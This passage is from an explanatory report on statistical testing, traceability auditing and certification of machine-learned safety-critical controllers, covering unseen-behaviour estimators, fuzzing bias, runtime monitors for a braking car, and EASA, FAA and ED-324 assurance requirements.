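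An artificial case gives the same result. If there are 1,000 equally likely classes, a formula in *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows that 3,000 random runs will miss about 50 of them on average. The next run then has about a 5% chance of landing in a new class. About 149 classes should have appeared exactly once, and dividing 149 by the 3,000 runs also gives about 5%. The engineer can therefore estimate this chance from the number of classes seen once and the number of runs, without knowing how many classes there are.

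The estimate is rough because so few classes were seen exactly once. Another 10,000 runs could easily produce 8 or 16 such classes instead of 12. If no class appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, which can't be right unless the tests have shown every possible class. A cautious remedy is to use a count of one instead of zero.

If all 10,000 runs also passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, well below the best estimate of 0.12% for the chance of new behaviour. Both figures can be right because new behaviour is often harmless. An auditor should not treat them as equally cautious, since one is an upper limit and the other is a best estimate.

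Eriksson distinguishes the next observation from two harder questions: how many new classes a longer campaign will find, and how many exist in total. For a campaign r times as long as the first, the classic Good–Toulmin estimate is

new classes ≈ r × (seen once) − r² × (seen twice) + r³ × (seen three times) − …

Suppose that in the 10,000 runs, 12 classes appeared once, five appeared twice, two appeared three times and the rest appeared much more often. For 5,000 more runs, r is 0.5 and the estimate is 6 − 1.25 + 0.25, or five new classes. When r is greater than 1, the later terms grow quickly and the formula becomes unusable. Estimating further ahead requires other methods and, eventually, assumptions about how common the rare classes are.

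### Choosing the classes

The same 10,000 runs of a warehouse robot can give almost any answer:

| How the engineer sorts the runs | Classes seen exactly once | Estimated chance of a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or no collision, with some of each | 0 | 0% |
| Route and closest approach to a shelf | 12 | 0.12% |
| Every position, to the nearest millimetre | 10,000 | 100% |

The estimate depends on how engineers sort test runs into classes. Sorting runs into just two outcomes can't reveal anything new because both have already occurred, while the finest sorting counts every run as new, however ordinary. Engineers should define the classes before they see the results, relate them to hazards and report the estimate for more than one definition.

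With coarse classes, the chance of finding a new fault can also exceed the chance of finding a new class. This can't happen if every fault counts as its own class. But if the classes record only routes and distances, and the robot drops a box on a familiar route, the fault appears in a class that the tests have already covered.

A run can also belong to many classes, for example when it passes through several cells of a state space. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example with blocks of program code. After 99 runs, four blocks have appeared exactly once. The hundredth run takes a rare path through about a thousand new blocks, which raises the number of blocks seen exactly once to 1,021. Dividing this number by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one block seen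 exactly once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

### How accurate the estimates are

Lee and Böhme tested this correction on eight real programs. They generated random tests for 24 hours, then continued for another 24 to measure how often the tests reached new code. Their estimator's median error was about a fifth of the ordinary Good-Turing estimator's. The difference affects when engineers stop testing. In SQLite, a database program, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. Their estimator showed this after seven minutes, and the ordinary one after almost six hours.

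The correction helped less where runs were short and the program had little code left to discover. For Libpng, the new estimator's error was 95% of the old one's. Both estimators also greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains none. In four programs with known bugs, the new estimator's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true probability. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but such an estimate is a poor measure of how dangerous the program is.

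Improving the formula for single-class runs has brought smaller gains. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a search program to construct an estimator for each sample. These estimators had a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good-Turing's, so their typical error was only about a tenth smaller.

Estimates of the total number of classes are less reliable. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, fitted six statistical distributions to the discovery of code in seven programs. The best-fitting distribution estimated the total reachable code no better than existing methods, which can be inaccurate and unstable. An auditor should be wary of claims such as "the tests have found 95% of all behaviours" when the total is an estimate.

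Researchers often group tests into arbitrary periods, such as 15 minutes, before estimating maximum coverage. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose checking the estimate by regrouping the same tests into periods of another length, such as 60 minutes. If the result changes much, the estimate is probably unreliable.

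### When the tests are not a random sample

All these formulas assume that the tests are independent draws from the same conditions. The fuzzers that search for crashes in controllers break this assumption by using earlier results to choose the next test. Each discovery helps the fuzzer make others, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this effect adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. It causes estimators designed for random testing to substantially underestimate the risk, and an engineer who relies on them may stop testing far too early.

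The existing corrections are not yet dependable. When Lee and Böhme let coverage guide the tests of their eight programs, one existing correction underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 in every program. Their own version overestimated it by a factor of about 30 on average. The simplest solution is to use guided tests to find faults and keep a separate random sample for the estimates. If engineers use that sample to retrain the controller, it will no longer be a fair test.

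Consecutive time steps in a simulated journey record nearly the same situation, as the rows of the VerticalCAS data did, so the independent units are the journeys, not the steps. If 30 journeys of 1,000 steps each are free of failures, up to 9.5% of journeys could still fail. Treating the 30,000 steps as independent would wrongly limit the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. Eriksson similarly argues that different days of catching butterflies are more plausibly independent than different specimens caught on one day. Even the journeys may be too closely related if all 30 took place on one foggy morning.

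Conditions also change after testing. If only their mix changes, for example because more driving happens in snow, engineers can recalculate the weighted rate from the existing results. They need new tests if something changes within a cell, such as a new kind of scooter or a scratched camera lens. An operator can monitor both kinds of change by comparing recent use with the profile and counting situations that fit no existing class.

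An attacker doesn't follow a profile. If one input in a billion disables a monitor, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using Good-Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker will find a vulnerability the tester missed. The estimate applies only if the attacker has no more resources and no better tool than the tester, which the tester can seldom know.

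### Repeating the same test

Some systems can give different responses to the same input. A language model may choose its words partly at random, and timing can change what a robot does, so passing a test once gives little information about the next attempt. Even after 20 passes in a row, the failure rate on that test could be as high as 14%.

Two systems can fail equally often for different reasons. Suppose both fail about ten of 1,000 tests, but one has a 1% chance of failing any test while the other always fails the same ten. Repeating the ten failed tests 20 times each would distinguish them, because the first system would fail about two of the 200 repeats and the second would fail all of them. Retrying after a failure would therefore help only the first system, where it would usually succeed.

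*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 language models. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four closely related versions. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single tries, and all five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. But when they had to be right across repeats and variants, they averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

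Part of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters for a system that has to work every time, such as a monitor that reads the same warning sign each day.

These scores don't measure how often the models would fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder than a random sample of simple questions would be. To estimate that rate, engineers would have to draw questions from the operational profile.

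Engineers would also have to decide how to divide the budget between new situations and repeats. To estimate an average failure rate, testing 10,000 different situations once is generally better than testing 1,000 ten times each, because results from repeats of one situation are related. Repeats are most useful where a failure would do the most harm, and engineers should count every failure there. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's majority vote over three runs was a sensible way to compare mutants, but a system that fails one time in five would pass such a vote about 90% of the time.

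## Auditing the link from hazards to tests and results

An auditor needs to know which hazard each test result concerns, because failing one time in five might be tolerable in a seat heater but not in a brake. A traceability matrix records this in a table that links each hazard and requirement to the tests and results that address it. Generic Letter 96-01 requested a similar comparison for reactors, where the list of things to test came from the schematic. For a learned controller, the auditor has to build that list from the hazards.

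Guidance on how to do this is thin. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), which proposes a way to check systems against the EU's AI Act, counts fragmented testing methods and limited procedural guidance among the persistent problems. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List the hazards, including those that arise when nothing has broken, such as hard braking for no reason in front of a lorry.
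2. Turn each hazard into required behaviours with numbers. State what the controller must do, what the monitor must do, how quickly and in which conditions.
3. Decide what the tests must exercise for each behaviour. If it depends on present conditions, use cells of the ODD. If it depends on what happened earlier, use classes of trajectory. If a recovered model describes it, use the model's states and transitions.
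4. Link each of these items to its tests, and each test to its oracle, its result and the exact version tested.
5. Rerun a random sample of the tests independently, and work out the verdicts again from the raw recordings.
6. Record every item that lacks a test, an adequate oracle or a reproducible result, and name the person who must fix it or accept the risk.

The auditor, not the supplier, should draw the sample in step 5. If one test record in ten is wrong, rerunning 29 tests chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one with a wrong record. Some systems respond differently to the same input, so a different result on the second run doesn't prove that the record was wrong. When the results differ, the auditor should repeat the test several times and compare how often it fails.

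### One row for a braking controller

Suppose a car has a learned controller that brakes for obstacles it detects with a camera. A lidar-based monitor can switch control to a simple safe controller. The ODD covers speeds up to 20 metres per second, dry and wet roads, and daylight, low sun and night. Four speed bands, two road surfaces and three kinds of light make 24 cells.

The safe controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and up to 0.6 seconds can pass before it starts. At a speed of v metres per second, the monitor must therefore hand over while the obstacle is at least

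0.6v + v² ÷ 16 metres

away, which is 37 metres at top speed. The invented row below has one column for each component.

| Entry | Learned controller | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | car hits a stationary obstacle | car hits a stationary obstacle |
| Required behaviour | stop before the obstacle | hand over at the calculated distance or earlier, so that the car stops before the obstacle |
| Tests | 120 track runs, five in each cell | 60 track runs, five in each dry cell, with the learned controller's brake commands disconnected |
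| Oracle | distance measured by the track's instruments | the same, plus the recorded time of hand-over |
| Result | all passed | all passed |
| Independent reruns | 15, all passed | 15, all passed |
| Cells covered | 24 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Gap | few runs in each cell | no tests on wet roads |

The testers disconnected the brake commands because otherwise the learned controller would have stopped the car every time and the monitor would never have had to act.

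If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 12 + 40 = 52 metres to stop from top speed. A monitor that hands over at 37 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. The monitor implements its formula correctly, but the formula is wrong for half the ODD. The developers have to change the formula before they run the missing wet-road tests.

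The learned controller's column is also weak, even though every cell is covered, because five runs without a failure in a cell can't rule out a failure rate of up to 45%. If the hazard is worst in low sun on a wet road, most of the next runs should be in those conditions.

### A row with no adequate oracle

The next row in the same matrix might concern pedestrians at dusk. The supplier has 500 runs that cover every relevant cell, and all of them passed. The oracle checks that the distance to the nearest pedestrian never fell below 2 metres, but it takes that distance from the car's own camera system. If the camera system misses a pedestrian completely, which is the most dangerous failure, it reports no distance and the run passes.

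An auditor can test the oracle by giving it runs with a known outcome. Suppose the supplier has 20 recordings in which the car struck a dummy, and the oracle rejects only eight. It misses 60% of those collisions, so the row should read "no adequate oracle" however many runs it lists. The supplier may not need to drive the 500 runs again. If another sensor recorded them, a person can mark where the pedestrians were, and a program can recalculate the distances.

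An oracle can also depend on the tested component in a less obvious way. Jhee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic*, designed automatic tests for a nuclear plant's protection system. The system trips when a reading crosses a setpoint, and some setpoints move during operation, so a fixed test value would not work. The test logic instead reads the current setpoint and calculates a value just beyond it:

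test value = current reading + (setpoint − current reading) × factor.

With a reading of 80, a setpoint of 90 and a factor of 1.2, the test value is 92 and the system should trip. If an error had moved the setpoint to 110, the test value would be 116, the system would still trip and the test would pass. Passing the test shows that the comparison works, but a separate check is needed to show that the setpoint is right.

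In simulation, Jhee and colleagues exercised every state and transition they had defined. The states, such as waiting for the next test, applying the test value and reporting a pass, belong to the test logic. Full coverage of the tester is useful, but an auditor shouldn't record it in the matrix as coverage of the protection system.

### Reading the matrix backwards

The auditor should also start from the tests and look for the requirement behind each one. Suppose a supplier has 40 tests with a plastic bag on the road, and no requirement mentions bags. The tests may be left over from an old project, or somebody may have added them after a car braked hard for a bag, without updating the requirements. In the second case the matrix lacks a hazard, and the people who wrote the tests may be the only ones who know about it.

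Some behaviour has neither a requirement nor a test. In ordinary software, code that no requirements-based test runs can point to such behaviour. A network has no equivalent, so the auditor has to look at what the system does. For example, a program could pick out every instance of hard braking in a random sample of journeys. If 197 of 212 were for obstacles and the other 15 were under bridges, the controller has learned a behaviour that nobody specified. The auditor would add needless braking to the list of hazards, set a limit on how often it may happen and ask for tests near bridges. A recovered decision tree could also show this behaviour if one of its branches led to braking without an obstacle.

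### What to redo after a change

Each result in the matrix comes from one version of the system. After an update, the hazards and most of the requirements still apply, but the results may not.

| Change | What usually remains usable | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the controller | hazards, cells, test inputs, independent oracles | test results, proofs, recovered models, failure-rate estimates, joint tests with the monitor |
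| Changing an alarm threshold | the network's recorded scores | miss and false-alarm rates, delays, hand-overs and closed-loop runs |
| Fitting a new sensor | hazards, and track tests that can be run again | sensor-fault tests, the simulator's model of the sensor, oracles that use it, joint failures, and everything under retraining if the network changes |

A threshold change takes the least work of these. If the testers stored each score, a program can apply the new threshold to the old recordings in minutes. But the recordings don't show what would have happened after an earlier or later intervention, so the testers have to repeat the closed-loop runs. A new sensor may also add conditions to the ODD, such as reflective surfaces for a lidar.

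An earlier approval does not automatically carry over when an unchanged network moves to another computer. This matters because developers usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it for a smaller one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the platform, to decide which parts of the assurance work need reassessing.

Regression tests check that an update has not broken something that used to work. For ordinary software, engineers can select the tests that run the changed lines. Retraining may change every weight, and almost every test uses most of them, so this selection doesn't work for a network. If the tests run in a fast simulator, the simplest answer is to run them all. If they need a track, the team could choose:

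- every test that an earlier version failed;
- for each hazard, the tests that the old version passed by the smallest margin;
- situations in which the old and new networks give very different outputs for the same recorded input;
- new random tests, because the developers may have trained the network on the old ones.

The team should compare the versions test by test, because the total number of failures can fall even when the new version makes one hazard worse. Suppose the old version failed 20 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 15. The new version may have fixed 17 of the old failures and introduced 12 others, all involving cyclists at night.

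### What EASA asks for

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, and published the second issue in March 2024. It describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must define what makes their data complete and correctly labelled, then verify the data against that definition. They must also measure performance on independent data that reflect real operation, and give a numerical limit on how much the network's performance could differ on new inputs.

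The objectives require the developer to show that no safety gaps remain anywhere in the ODD. This is demanding, given how few cells the VerticalCAS simulations reached. For now, EASA will accept only networks trained offline with labelled examples, and none at levels A or B, the two highest of aviation's assurance levels. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for those whose failure would have minor effects, and E, for those whose failure would not affect safety.

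For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote questions that regulators could ask developers. They include whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how it connects to the safety assessment, and what may need independent assessment. These questions fit the columns of a traceability matrix well. EASA also suggests that a software tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a program that determines whether tests pass needs close scrutiny if nobody checks its results.

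Binding rules are not yet in place. From 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, EASA consulted on a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal, applying the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may run without a person present. That draft is guidance and does not replace the rule proposal.

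### The FAA's characteristics and the Collins network

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual applications instead of a general framework. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column applies the characteristics to the braking controller.

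| Characteristic | What the FAA means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | difference between commanded and correct braking |
| Behaviour | outputs inside and outside the ODD | response to an obstacle, and to fog that the ODD excludes |
| Expected error | a statistical measure of error in use | average braking error on new journeys |
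| Level of confidence | a statistical assessment of how good the output is | upper limit on that error, with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | change in output after a change in input | change in braking when the image darkens slightly |
| Data completeness | data cover the range of valid inputs | share of ODD cells that contain data |

The FAA defines a model's output inside the ODD as "intended" and its output outside the ODD as "unintended". Taken literally, this definition would make needless braking under a bridge intended behaviour, because bridges are part of the ODD. An auditor should therefore check behaviour against the requirements as well as the ODD boundary.

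The FAA tried its approach on a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded this in an approved Issue Paper, a document the FAA uses for unusual certification questions.

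The function was level D because it only gives advice and a pilot makes the decision. Its developers presumably also had an unusually good oracle, since they could compare the network with the algorithm it replaced. A braking controller trained on camera images has neither advantage. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, regard the project as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. The case supports that conclusion mainly for simple advisory functions.

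The FAA's June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, is more cautious about critical systems. It examines verification methods and safeguards that act during flight. It concludes that assurance methods need significant advances, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report may not reflect newer methods.

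### A standard that is still a draft

Developers on both sides of the Atlantic are waiting for a common standard that EUROCAE and SAE International are writing in a joint committee with members from industry, universities and the authorities. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

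The date has slipped. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The first issue will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and then stay fixed, at levels C and D. Developers can't use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B, which would probably include an aircraft function as critical as emergency braking. The committee plans a second issue that covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

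### The process or the finished model

The FAA objects to the delay, but its deeper objection is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It offers the six characteristics as an alternative because an applicant has to measure them on the deployed system.

The case for checking the finished model is strong. Two training runs that follow the same careful procedure can produce different networks, and only one will be used on the aircraft. Converting that network to run on the aircraft's computer can change its behaviour again. Even good training records do not show how the network responds to low sun or whether it brakes under bridges.

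The committee argues that controlling development guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee's objectives become stricter as the effect of a failure becomes more serious. EASA gives another reason for controlling development, which is that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. Tests alone also can't establish very low failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

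The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. The committee calls its approach performance-based. EASA speaks of assuring the learning, but it also prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the fixed model that developers install. The FAA asked Collins about training data and tools.

Measurements of the finished model are better evidence than process records that a required behaviour is present, so an auditor shouldn't close a row of the matrix with process records alone. But a test result means little if the developers trained the network on the test cases, and the auditor usually can't detect that from the network itself. To check, the auditor needs records of where the data came from and who had access to it. If the supplier of a closed component won't share these records, the auditor can write new tests that the supplier has never seen.

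### Roads and reactors

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and strongly recommends MC/DC for the most critical conventional software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian against low sun. It calls for developers to look for unknown dangerous scenarios, which resembles the search for behaviour that no requirement describes. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

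Nuclear guidance still relies largely on written logic. The regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in 2024, but these do not provide a route to approval for a learned protection system. The system Jhee and colleagues worked on uses fixed hardware logic, so its auditors can still compare tests with a drawing of that logic.

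### Assurance cases

A matrix shows which evidence exists for each hazard, but not why that evidence should be enough. Developers can explain why in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around such a case. AMLAS is a University of York method for building assurance cases for components that use machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues list both among the documents that the ED-324 committee drew on.

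For the braking system, the main claim might be that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle anywhere in its ODD more often than a stated rate. It could rest on four narrower claims:

- The learned controller stops in time in nearly all situations.
- The monitor hands over early enough when the controller does not.
- The two rarely fail together.
- The tests used the same version that is in the cars.

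Track runs support the first two claims, joint tests support the third, and version records support the fourth. The argument also has to include its assumptions, for example that the car can always brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the matrix this assumption was hidden inside a formula, but once it is written out, a reviewer who knows about wet roads can object to it.

Developers usually write assurance cases to win approval. A team that starts from the claim "the monitor hands over early enough" will tend to collect evidence for it, and a long, orderly argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Reviewers can counter this by asking what would make each claim false and then looking for it. For the monitor, that might be a fallen branch too thin for the lidar to detect, or a second obstacle that appears during the hand-over. If the developers have no answer for a case,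 the reviewer should add it to the matrix as an open gap and not accept the claim until somebody has tested that case.
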